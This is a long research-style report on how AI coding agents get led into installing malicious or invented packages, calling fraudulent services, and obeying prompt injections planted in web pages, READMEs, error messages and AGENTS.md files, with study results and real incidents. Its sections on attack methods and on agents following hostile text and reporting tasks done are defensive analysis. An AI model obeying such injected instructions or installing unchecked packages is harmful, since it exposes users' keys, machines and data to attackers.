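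Ahrefs found that at least 12% of traffic to llms.txt files came from bots that collect, grade or study the files rather than use their contents.

These figures make it less likely that llms.txt was the source of every installation in the Pandex experiment, but they don't rule it out, partly because crawlers such as GPTBot collect pages in bulk to train a model, while coding agents request a single page in the middle of a task. In Ahrefs's data, AI agents such as Claude Code, together with the tools that serve them, made up 10.5% of the traffic, and training crawlers made up 5.3%. A study that counts only crawlers will miss the agents. This applies to Semrush's two-month study, and probably also to a test by EZY Research, which placed llms.txt files on 83 sites from April to July 2026. According to Something Inc., a marketing agency, that test logged visits from named AI crawlers and compared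 them with the same crawlers' visits to robots.txt, the older file that tells search engines what they may fetch.

The average llms.txt file is also very different from a software vendor's. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* examined 584,107 of the files and found that a single website plugin had produced about two thirds of them. A coding agent has no reason to visit a file that a plugin generated for a holiday home or a bicycle shop. The Pandex scan looked at large companies, many of which publish software tools that developers use daily. If the 3% of files with readers mostly belong to software vendors, the average is of little use for judging the files that matter here.

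The census does support the suspicion that owners neglect the format. Around 2.5% of the files, or nearly 15,000, were on parked domains (registered addresses with no real site) and advertised those domains to agents. A small share contained instructions aimed at the model reading the file. Webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) separately audited 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, found that 110 published llms.txt, and concluded that none of the 110 had any control that would detect a change to it. An outsider can't see much of a company's internal monitoring, so "none" may be too strong. Still, a company that doesn't notice when someone edits the file is unlikely to notice when a package named in it disappears.

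On balance, Pandex has shown that coding agents inside real companies install packages under names that honest vendors published but nobody owned. The laboratory tests show that an agent can get such a name from the vendor's documentation without help. It is plausible but unproven that the agents in the companies' own sessions got the names from llms.txt in particular.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* recommends that companies clean up their documentation, because agents are unlikely to stop following it soon. But a company that corrects only its llms.txt file may leave the same install command in its manual, in other people's tutorials and in models trained on any of them. If the vendor registers the unclaimed package name itself, the command becomes safe wherever an agent finds it.

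### Names that models invent

An agent can use a wrong package name even if nobody has published that name. A language model generates package names as it does other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely name may not belong to a real package. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* uses that term for registering such names in advance and filling the packages with malicious code.

Registries such as npm can block the lookalike names that typosquatters rely on, but names invented by a model are harder to catch. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) points out that a name assembled from plausible parts may not resemble any real package closely enough for the registry to flag it.

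The attack works only if the model invents the same name repeatedly. A name that comes up only once is useless to an attacker, because the agent will have moved on by the time the attacker could register it. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) describes an early test of this by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. He put 2,500 coding questions, covering five programming environments, to several language models and noted which invented names came back. One was huggingface-cli, an understandable mistake because a real package offers that tool as an optional extra, and the correct command puts "cli" in square brackets after the package's name.

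Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in the next three months. Some of these downloads must have come from mirrors and scanners, and the count doesn't show how many came from people following a model's advice. Even a small fraction of 30,000 would be a lot for an empty package, though, and few of those people would have been using agents. As with stale documentation, the weakness existed before agents could run commands.

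A 2025 USENIX Security paper found that 19.7% of the packages that models named did not exist. Most articles quote this figure, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The 16 models tested were of an earlier generation and had to answer from memory, whereas a current coding agent can look a name up. The average also combines very different rates, since commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the names they gave and openly available models at least 21.7%. The 19.7% is a share of package names, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of programs contained an invented package. Nor does it mean that a fifth of installations are dangerous, because most invented names have no owner and trying to install them fails.

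Trend Micro found that coding agents that reasoned before answering and searched the live web invented package names at roughly half the rate of models that did neither. It also tried connecting the agent to outside tools that validate packages as it writes code. Trend Micro sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but its finding about ordinary agent features makes the problem look smaller.

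Tests by the Chinese technology company Tencent produced rates of up to 40%, twice the USENIX average. Because this is the top of a range, it serves as a warning about the worst cases but isn't good evidence that models have become less reliable. The rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. Models have much more room to invent packages when asked for something obscure than when asked for a common task, which leads to a few famous packages they all know. It would therefore be unwise to apply any of these percentages to an agent released in late 2026.

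*HalluSquatting*, a paper from July 2026, describes the same problem with code repositories. A repository's address on a site such as GitHub contains an account name and a project name. A model may get the project name right but the account name wrong, and if that account or project doesn't exist, a stranger can create it. An agent that downloads the repository and follows its setup steps then runs the stranger's code, even though no package registry is involved. New and renamed projects seem especially exposed. OpenClaw had three names within about three months, and a model trained before the last change would not know the current address.

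Churchill reports one near miss that closely resembles the theory. An engineer at the software company Softjourn was about to install a package that the editor's coding agent had recommended. Softjourn requires a person to check any package an AI system suggests. The engineer looked at the source code repository, found that it was a few days old and that the package had almost no downloads, and stopped. The package contained malicious code.

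Churchill says that the model invented the name and an attacker had already registered it. That is possible but very hard to establish afterwards. Once a package exists, a name the model invented looks the same as one the attacker chose and the agent found on a web page. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a full record of what the agent read, or evidence that the model produced the name before anyone had registered it. Either way, the story is useful evidence that agents recommend new malicious packages to working engineers.

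### Why search stops helping once someone registers the name

Searching reduces invented names in two ways. An agent that searches for a package by its function will find the names of real packages, so it has less need to guess. If it has already guessed a name, it can search for that name. A package that doesn't exist has no registry page, manual or forum threads, so the search returns pages about other packages, and a competent model can conclude that it has made a mistake. The package manager gives a similar warning when it fails to find the name.

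Both warnings work only while the name is unregistered. Suppose a model tends to invent a certain name for a package that reads calendar files. On Monday, an agent searches for the name, finds nothing, and picks a well-known alternative. On Tuesday, an attacker registers the name and writes a page describing a package with that purpose. On Wednesday, another agent makes the same guess and finds the attacker's registry page, so the search that would have exposed the mistake on Monday now appears to confirm it. The page has little competition in the search results because nobody else has written about a package that didn't exist.

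The package manager's command likewise succeeds instead of returning an error. If the attacker has made the package work, the agent's calendar task succeeds too. The package's age and lack of users might still expose it, if anything in the process checks them.

Researchers measure how often a model invents packages by comparing the names in its answers with a list of existing packages. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, it is on the list and counts as correct. The measured rate therefore excludes invented names that can do harm today and includes only those that might do harm later. If attackers registered every name that models commonly invent, the rate would fall almost to zero even though the danger would be at its highest.

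Trend Micro found that live search halved the rate at which agents named nonexistent packages. That is a real gain as long as most such names are unregistered, but it doesn't mean that search halves the risk of installing something malicious. Search also leads agents to documentation like that in the Pandex study, where a genuine page gives the wrong package name and checking the vendor's own site only turns up the same mistake.

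## Generated code that calls a fraudulent service

A coding agent can expose its user to an attacker without installing anything, because a program also depends on the remote services it calls. The program relies on whoever runs such a service, much as it relies on the people who maintain its packages. It usually acts on the service's replies, but no package manager lists the service as a dependency.

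### Why package scanners miss a remote service

A package scanner compares the packages in a project with records of known malicious ones and can raise an alarm if it finds a match. One such record in a public database, OSV's *MAL-2026-3381* (2026), describes a PyPI package called solana-scanner that searched the victim's files for cryptocurrency wallet keys. The entry gives the package's registry and name, and entries of this kind can also list the affected versions.

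Even when attackers compromise a genuine package, defenders can search for the affected versions. In December 2024, attackers took over an account that could publish @solana/web3.js, a JavaScript library with about 400,000 weekly downloads, and released versions that stole private keys. CNCF TAG Security's *Solana Web3.js* identifies them as 1.95.6 and 1.95.7, so project owners could check whether their projects used either one.

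A web address in a program has no package name or version number for a package scanner to check. The code that contacts a fraudulent service may be only a few lines long and use a popular, harmless package for sending web requests, so the scanner detects only that package. The service runs on the attacker's computer, where nobody else can inspect it. The attacker could return correct answers for a month and then start stealing, without any change to the program that calls the service. A list of known scam addresses or a limit on outgoing network connections might block the connection, but package scanners don't provide either.

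### A trading script that gave away a private key

On 21 November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader known online as r_ocky.eth reported losing about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT had written. The trader wanted a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, and later published the whole conversation.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes the trader's exchange with ChatGPT. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum instead of Solana. When the trader corrected it, ChatGPT produced a general Solana script that used a genuine library. Both versions were harmless. The trader then specified that the script had to buy from pump.fun, which had no official trading API. ChatGPT's next version sent the order to SolanaApis, a fraudulent service that offered pump.fun trading.

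The order included the wallet's private key, which lets anyone who has it move everything in the wallet. A legitimate trading service never asks for this key. The user's program signs the transaction with it and sends only the signature, which the service can check without seeing the key. The code did not hide what it was sending. heise online's *ChatGPT* points out that a comment in the script labelled the data for the request, with the private key directly below. The trader had also used their main wallet instead of a separate one for testing.

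The script failed at first, and the trader went back to ChatGPT with error messages several times before the script ran. The debugging did not expose the problem, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the successful run.

*I never expected that AI stole my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) reports that the trader followed the money to an address that had collected over $100,000 in apparently stolen funds. BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024) gives a lower figure of up to $75,000 for the scammer's wallet. Either amount suggests other victims, but doesn't show how many of them had used an AI system.

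A person ran this script, but a coding agent could have written, corrected and run it without anyone reading it. If the key was in the developer's environment, the agent might not have needed to ask for it.

### Training data or live search?

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the theft a case of AI poisoning. Azuma and heise online both wrote that ChatGPT had learned the fake service from contaminated training data. Scam Sniffer, another security company, agreed and pointed to a GitHub account that had recently created several repositories to promote the service.

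CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reported these views, but its editors added a note disagreeing with them. One of the trader's screenshots showed a "sources" section, which suggested that ChatGPT had searched the web and failed to recognise a scam in the results.

The dates strongly support the editors' view. Yu found that the fake service's domain was registered only two months before the theft. The model involved was probably GPT-4o, since BornCity attributes the code to "ChatGPT 4.0". According to OpenAI's release notes, the training data for GPT-4o in ChatGPT ended in November 2023 for versions used before 29 January 2025. If GPT-4o did write the code, its training data ended about ten months before the domain existed.

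The search explanation also fits what ChatGPT could do at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced the feature on 31 October, three weeks before the theft, for paying subscribers and people on a waiting list. ChatGPT could decide to search on its own, so the trader could have received search results without asking for them.

The model probably did not invent the address, because an invented address would be unlikely to match the domain of a working scam that offered the function the trader had just requested.

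Live search was therefore very probably the source, although nobody has published the search query or the pages that ChatGPT read. Sophos found better evidence when it investigated another cryptocurrency theft, in which the victim's browser history showed the whole path from a ChatGPT search to a fake wallet service.

The cause matters because the two routes need different responses. A search provider can drop the fraudulent pages as soon as it learns about them, but taking the pages down doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them in training. Search is also faster for the attacker, who can find victims within weeks instead of waiting for a new model. Chen, Saba and colleagues open with the theft as an example of scams absorbed in training, but it probably happened through search results, which their study excludes.

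### How the attackers promoted the fake service

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes what the security company Netcraft found when it investigated SolanaApis. The attackers ran the service at two addresses and promoted it with blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake GitHub accounts shared a trading program called Moonshot-Volume-Bot, with the malicious service hidden in its code. The accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures, social media pages and a believable history of programming work.

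Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some appear to have built their projects with AI tools, including the code editor Cursor.

Rashid concludes that the attackers designed the accounts to get into AI training data and that the campaign reached developers through AI code suggestions. Both conclusions are uncertain, because tutorials and convincing accounts also deceive people and help pages rank in ordinary search, and a developer who uses Cursor can still paste in code from GitHub by hand. The report has no information on whether any of the five lost money. Netcraft sells services that detect and take down scams, so it has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously.

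The scale of the promotion is less doubtful and helps explain why the fake service was easy to find. Chen, Saba and colleagues note that the service's documentation used nearly the same words as the trader's request. Genuine third-party services existed but required more programming, so the fake one looked like the closest match. The attackers behind the fake OpenClaw installers exploited a similar shortage of official pages.

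Taking down individual pages did not end the campaign. GitHub quickly removed a repository that the trader reported, but in August 2025 Chen, Saba and colleagues found the service still running, with its main site on a new domain.

Netcraft also asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands and received 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. None was a scam at the time, but an attacker could register some of those 28, as slopsquatters do with package names. Live search can also return a wrong address. When a Netcraft researcher asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the top link led to an imitation hosted on Google Sites.

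### Turning scam sites into programming requests

Scam2Prompt, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often models write malicious addresses into code when no attacker interferes with the conversation. Chen, Saba and colleagues started with two public lists of scam sites, with about 307,000 entries in total. Most of the sites were dead or unsuitable, which left 28,570 pages with readable text.

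A language model read each page and wrote programming requests that someone interested in the page's subject might make. The researchers gave these more than 265,000 requests to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. They extracted every web address from the resulting programs and checked it with three scam detectors, including Google Safe Browsing. They counted a program as malicious if any detector flagged an address in it.

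Three models wrote requests and four answered them, which made twelve pairings. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address, with a range from 3.19% to 5.94%. The rate changed little when the researchers made the models' output more random.

Every request behind the one-in-24 figure came from the text of a scam page, and the subjects leaned towards cryptocurrency trading and other areas that attract fraud. The share of ordinary programs that call a scam service is probably much lower, but the study doesn't measure it.

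The researchers then built a harder test from the 3,150 requests that had drawn a malicious address from all four models. They kept all the requests that did not mention a known scam address and a sample of those that did. After three people had removed unsuitable ones, 1,377 remained, about half of them unrelated to cryptocurrency. Seven models released in 2025 produced these results:

| Model | Malicious address, share of all requests | Refused | Malicious address, share of completed answers |
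|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first largely because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

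Other publications may give slightly different figures. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of similar tests, describes an earlier version with 1,559 requests and rates from 12.7% to 43.8%.

Chen, Saba and colleagues warn that these are stress-test rates, because they chose requests that had already fooled four models. When they retested GPT-4o, one of the four, two months later, it produced a malicious address for only half of the requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also have contributed, since a request that fools a model once will not always fool it again. All the models in the table are now more than a year old, and newer ones could do better or worse.

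### Did the models remember the addresses?

Chen, Saba and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. They point out that all four original models produced 2,029 malicious domains in common, although three different companies trained them.

Some of this overlap could come from guessing. A request can name a fraudulent service without giving its address, and a model can often build a plausible address from the name. Models that guess from the same name will tend to produce the same address, whether or not they have seen the site. In the paper's worked example, the request is for a script that uses YoMix, a service for hiding where bitcoins came from. The models responded with addresses on a different domain from the scam page behind the request, and the detectors flagged those too. Comments in Grok's code described the address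 as an assumption that the user should verify.

A developer who asks for code to use a named scam service has already found the scam, and the model fails by not warning them. In the Solana case, the trader named a genuine platform and ChatGPT introduced the fraudulent service, which is a more serious failure. The benchmark's headline rates count both kinds of failure together.

### The one test with search switched on

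Web search was off in all the tests described so far. Chen, Saba and colleagues then turned it on for GPT-4o and told the model to check whether the addresses in its code were safe and to refuse if they were not. The share of requests that led to a malicious address fell from 50.04% to 29.41%.

The researchers added search and the safety instruction together, so either or both could explain the improvement. They also don't report how many of the remaining malicious addresses came from the search results. In many of the failures, the search found nothing about the address, or nothing that clearly marked it as a scam, and the model used it. The run mainly tests search as a way to check an address. It provides little evidence about the danger in the Solana case, where search probably supplied the address.

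General-purpose safety filters caught few of the malicious programs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the roughly 3,450, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. The researchers gave Nvidia's filter an explicit category for scam services, but it caught no more than 0.7% of any model's malicious programs. Code that calls a scam service looks much like code that calls a genuine one, and telling them apart requires information about who owns the address.

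Chen, Saba and colleagues therefore recommend checking every address in generated code with scam detectors before the user receives it. They used the same kind of detectors to score the models, so this check would have caught every malicious address they counted. It would miss scams that no detector has flagged yet. During the study, the researchers reported live scam domains missing from the list kept by MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and MetaMask has since added 62 of them. SolanaApis was about two months old when ChatGPT recommended it, and it may well have been missing from such lists too.

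## Web pages that tell the agent what to do

In the Solana theft, a web page probably misled ChatGPT with a false fact. Indirect prompt injection instead uses instructions, such as a request to change a setting or send a file. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a type of social engineering (manipulation by deceit).

Lee and colleagues examined eight widely used coding agents in 2025 and found that seven had a built-in tool that could bring an attacker's web text into the model's input. Four agents could search the web, four could fetch a page from its address, and four had a browser, with some overlap. The eighth had none of these tools but could still read hostile text in files. The paper doesn't name the agents, and their makers have probably changed them since.

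### How retrieved text becomes an action

Before each step, the harness assembles the model's input. For the developer who wants reports exported as PDF files, that would include the agent maker's general instructions, the developer's request, the error message and the text of a page about PDF packages. The model receives all of this as one long sequence and continues it. If the continuation contains a tool call, the call doesn't show whether the idea came from the developer or from the page.

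*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agent makers deliberately mix the text of web pages with the text of the task. An agent can't apply a page's advice to a task unless the model processes both together.

Model makers add special markers to show where the user's message, the model's own reasoning and a tool's output each start. They then train the model to obey the user's text and to treat a tool's output as information. The model has to learn this distinction from examples, and it can get it wrong.

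Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the way a text was written affected how models internally represented its source far more than its label did. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's label from the model's internal activity. The training text was identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then labelled text from real users as tool output. In the four models they tested, the classifiers gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than 20% of being a tool's.

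This confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey. The researchers put one hostile request into many web pages, framed it in different ways, and asked an agent to summarise each page. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifiers rated the request least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like them. The request never changed, so its content can't explain the difference, but some framings may have been more persuasive for other reasons. The classifiers have been tried only on openly available models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may separate the sources better.

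### Crude commands and plausible advice

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injection attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct commands to visiting agents, and models would often obey.

That now works much less well. In another experiment, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell planted a command in a web page to upload a file of secrets. Most of the OpenAI models they tested obeyed in no more than 2% of the attacks, although a small one obeyed in 26%. When the researchers disguised the same command more carefully, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. They conclude that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but still don't reliably track who is speaking. If so, a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

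OpenAI likewise reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is a 2025 email that looked like a colleague's routine follow-up about staffing changes. In testing, the email got ChatGPT to send out an employee's details half the time. OpenAI says filters that screen incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It also says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. However, OpenAI is more likely to hear about some attacks than others, and successful ones may go unnoticed.

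Coding agents are easily misled by plausible advice because they often open a page to find steps to follow. *Mind the Web* (2025) tested hostile commands disguised as helpful guidance for the agent's current task, and they worked even on agents with built-in safety mechanisms. Xu and colleagues report that paper's attack success rate as over 80% across five web agents.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found much the same with README files, the introductory documents that come with a software project. Almost any setup step looks relevant during an installation, and agents followed planted instructions wherever they appeared in the file. The agents also opened links in the files and carried out the instructions they found there.

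Refusing every instruction on a web page would make an agent much less useful, because an honest installation guide is also a list of commands written by a stranger. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user, and a dishonest guide can be nearly identical to an honest one up to the last step.

### A website that helps before it harms

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published an attack of this kind, which they call Earn-then-Exploit. A fraudulent website first gives the agent several pieces of correct help, which the agent can check. The site then presents a harmful action as the next step of the same job.

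The researchers built 56 simulated company environments from eight areas of work, such as IT operations and personnel records, and seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or running untrusted code. In each one, the agent could finish its task without taking the harmful action. They tested Codex with GPT-5.5, ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus.

An attack counted as successful only if the simulated company's server recorded the intended change, regardless of what the agent reported. Untrusted code had to run, not just be downloaded. The researchers tried each environment up to twice and counted it as a success if either attempt worked.

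The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 environments on Codex, 38 on ZCode and 34 on QwenCode, an average of 71.4%. Four established injection methods averaged between 19.6% and 32.1% in the same environments. When the website was honest throughout, none of the agents took a harmful action.

The second attempt raises all of these figures. If the two attempts were independent, an average of 71.4% would mean that a single attempt worked between 47% and 71% of the time.

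The comparison with the older methods was also uneven, since only the new attack had prior help. A further experiment on Codex and ZCode corrected this by giving the same amount of help to two of the older methods, one that adapts the hostile request to the surrounding page and one that refines its wording by trial and error.

| Attack | Codex, no prior help | Codex, five helpful steps | ZCode, no prior help | ZCode, five helpful steps |
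|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| Request adapted to the page | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| Wording refined by trial | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Without any helpful steps first, the new attack succeeded in 14 environments on Codex, only one more than the best older attack. With five helpful steps, every attack in the table did better, and the two older ones succeeded more than half the time on ZCode. A site's earlier usefulness therefore seems to be a danger in itself, whatever attack method follows.

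On Codex, the five helpful steps weren't enough on their own either. They raised the success rate by about nine percentage points for the page-adapted attack and about 61 for the new one. When the researchers kept the steps but removed any one of five persuasive features from the website, success on Codex fell to 29% or less. ZCode was less sensitive to these removals, with success rates between 41% and 54%.

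Xu and colleagues call the effect trust-like behaviour and acknowledge that they can't say how it arises inside the model. After five steps that worked, the model's input contains a long record of following instructions from this source, so the model may follow the sixth by continuing that pattern, without assessing the website. A test in which one site gave the help and another made the harmful request would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

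Under either explanation, the agent's own checks don't stop the attack. They show that the site's earlier advice was accurate, which makes it reasonable to believe the site's next factual claim but doesn't show that the user wants the next action. In one of the test environments, an agent had to connect two business systems and did so successfully with a component from a fake software marketplace. The marketplace then displayed a notice that another package was mandatory. The agent loaded it and restarted the system, which let the attacker run code inside the company. The agent reported that everything was done, and the original task was complete.

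### How far the experiment applies to software supply

That example is similar to the attacks on packages, but most of the 56 environments aren't. Seven are about software development and release, and eight end with the agent running untrusted code. One environment is in both groups, so together they make up 14, or a quarter of the total. The others involve actions such as deleting archives or sending unauthorised letters.

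Across the three agents, the attack succeeded in 13 of 21 software development cases (62%), somewhat below the overall average. Xu and colleagues suggest that dependencies between systems and approval steps gave the agents more chances to pause. The paper gives no separate total for running untrusted code, but subtracting the other six kinds of harm from the overall figure leaves 16 successes in 24 cases.

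These smaller figures need some caution. The paper states that all three agents sent the unauthorised letters in every environment, but its commentary says that ZCode resisted nearly all of those requests. This contradiction doesn't affect the overall rates.

All the companies and brands were fictional, and the attacks ran on a closed network with a local search index that contained the attackers' pages. The task prompts included a neutral hint about searching. The attacker needed to know the company's workflow and what the agent would search for, which outsiders usually don't know. The results show what can happen once an agent relies on a well-prepared hostile site, but not how often agents encounter one.

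The attack's success rate also varied with the model version. The attack succeeded against ZCode in 25.0% of the environments with the older GLM-5.1, compared with 67.9% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers found that the older model checked more and refused more often, while the newer one went ahead with the task. Newer models are therefore not necessarily safer against this kind of fraud, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

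When the researchers put harmless versions of these pages, containing only genuine advice, on the public web, ZCode followed the advice on 43 of the 46 pages it retrieved. It rejected the other three because the tasks concerned a company's internal operations and the advice came from outside.

The test by Xu and colleagues supports the claim that one agent can find and adopt a stranger's useful page. They conclude more broadly that the attack remains effective on the public web, but the test included no harmful request for the agent to accept or refuse. The search was probably also easier than usual, since the tasks involved invented products that few other pages would mention. The paper also tests a defence that stops a web page from authorising sensitive actions.

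### An error with a ready-made fix

Agents also accept instructions that promise to repair something. In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a demonstration by its researchers Hall and Engelbrecht (2026). The demonstration starts with a developer who has downloaded an unfamiliar project from GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running.

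The project's setup notes look ordinary, and its files don't contain the attacker's final command. Claude Code installs the listed packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message that includes a command to fix it. Claude Code runs that command, starting a setup script that fetches text from a place the attacker controls and runs it. The attacker then has remote control of the machine, with the developer's permissions and access to any keys stored there, while the developer sees two lines of routine output.

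Each step is reasonable given the one before it. Claude Code only had to decide whether to run a documented fix for a common kind of error, not whether to give a stranger control of the machine.

In the 0DIN demonstration, the error message and the setup notes both recommended a command that belonged to the project itself. The attacker had written both, so the agent had two sources that agreed. This may explain why the result differed from the installation tests by Bagmar and Saraf, in which agents always refused a package name planted in an error message.

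Claude Code could have read the setup script first, but agents don't seem to do this reliably. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar task for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Opus scrolled carefully through the README, then ran the setup script without opening it. Neither of the two models tested inspected the script in any run. Reading the script in the 0DIN case would have helped only partly, because Claude Code would have seen that it fetched and ran some text, but not what the text was. The attacker could also change that text at any time without touching the project.

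Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they ran the demonstration or how often it worked, and they mention no victims. 0DIN also sells security products. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would probably have run the same command.

The demonstration also begins with a link that the developer supplies, whereas in an attack through web search, a search result would have to lead the agent to the project. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that an attacker could place the link in a tutorial, among other places, but they didn't test whether a searching agent would follow it.

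A real theft in April 2026 involved the web more closely. The security company Field Effect investigated a Mac on which the code editor Cursor, running Claude Code, had downloaded and started AMOS, the same stealer that the fake OpenClaw repository offered to Mac users. The download came from a domain that earlier reports had linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code.

The malware searched for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and had uploaded stolen data to the attackers less than two minutes after the first download. It later installed a hidden program to keep access to the machine. Coding agents normally download scripts and open many files in quick succession, so the theft was hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

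Field Effect thinks the attackers deceived the user, who then had the agent run the commands. It doesn't reproduce the user's request or the page behind it, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed to the mistake. Still, a coding agent did run malware on a real machine, and data left the machine as a result. Most of the other evidence on hostile instructions comes from tests.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

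A hostile web page works only if the model mistakes its text for the user's words, even though the harness labels it as tool output. Rule files such as AGENTS.md don't face that obstacle. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that both Claude Code and Codex insert these files into a user message, and that Claude Code adds an instruction to follow them exactly. If an attacker can place a rule file in the right folder, the harness therefore presents the attacker's text with the user's authority.

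In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that was aimed at Codex and written to look like ordinary engineering notes. A coding agent following the file tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package that npm has since removed, but Forever Security's software blocked the installation.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security notes that a website can make a browser save a file to that folder without the user clicking anything, under a name the website chooses. The researchers built a page that did this and showed that Codex would then follow the instructions in the file. This proves the route works, but not that the attacker used it. The user may also have downloaded the file deliberately, or it may have arrived inside an archive.

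The case caused no known harm. The software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, and Forever Security names no other victims.

In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) summarises the company's later tests. With the attacker's file in place, Codex ran the code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the real package, which the researchers ran only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would run the attacker's command too. The file works only if Codex trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

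According to Markovic, agents refuse a short request to install the package but accept the same request within a long, dull document. This matches the pattern on web pages, where advice that fits the surrounding content works better than a bare command.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file. It asked for a settings change that would send the user's login token to an attacker, and Claude Code complied about half the time. The two percentages come from different attacks with different consequences, so they don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that a single file can now reach both agents, because since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md.

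KIberblick also notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that all the figures come from the company itself. Its claim that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder is hard to interpret, because it says in the same post that half of the companies it measured have employees who use such agents at all. Both can be true only if nearly every company with agents also runs them in Downloads.

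Google Cloud provides independent evidence that attackers plant files for coding tools. It describes a malicious Cursor settings file in a fake coding challenge, which security scanners missed for several days. Opening the project folder in an editor led to a download of hostile code. The editor's own automation read the file, so the attacker didn't need to persuade a model.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the rule file in its folder is working as intended. That seems too generous. Codex already distinguishes between trusted and untrusted folders, so OpenAI could make it never trust a folder that any website can write to.

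## What agents check before they install a package

An agent can pick up a bad package name from a hostile page, an outdated manual or its own memory, but it can still catch the mistake just before it runs the install command. To test this step, Bagmar and Saraf gave coding agents software projects with flawed setup documentation and recorded what the agents installed, in a study from July 2026.

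In the study, a safe installation requires a trusted source, the intended package name and a version without known vulnerabilities. A package can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A package from an untrusted registry can have the right name, and an old release with a known vulnerability can have the right name and come from a trusted source.

### Twelve flawed projects

Bagmar and Saraf wrote twelve scenarios in five classes: wrong names, untrusted sources, vulnerable versions, tampered installer settings, and package names in error messages. The agent received a request to read the project's files, install all the dependencies, and check that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security, and nobody supervised the agent.

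The researchers ran the scenarios with nine combinations of harness and model. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, listed from largest to smallest. GitHub's Copilot CLI ran Opus and Sonnet. Codex ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, and the code editor Cursor chose a model automatically. All runs took place in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

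Four of the name scenarios and the version scenario each used ten packages, with three runs per package, so each combination had 30 runs. The other scenarios each used one package and ten runs.

An agent got credit only if it avoided or questioned the package before installing it. A later warning counted as a miss, because a package's code can run during installation. The misspelt packages did not exist, so commands to install them failed. The researchers still counted these attempts as misses, because the same command would install an attacker's package if the attacker had registered the name. They decided most results by applying fixed rules to the agent's commands and the state of the project afterwards. A language model helped judge some individual runs in scenarios with mixed results.

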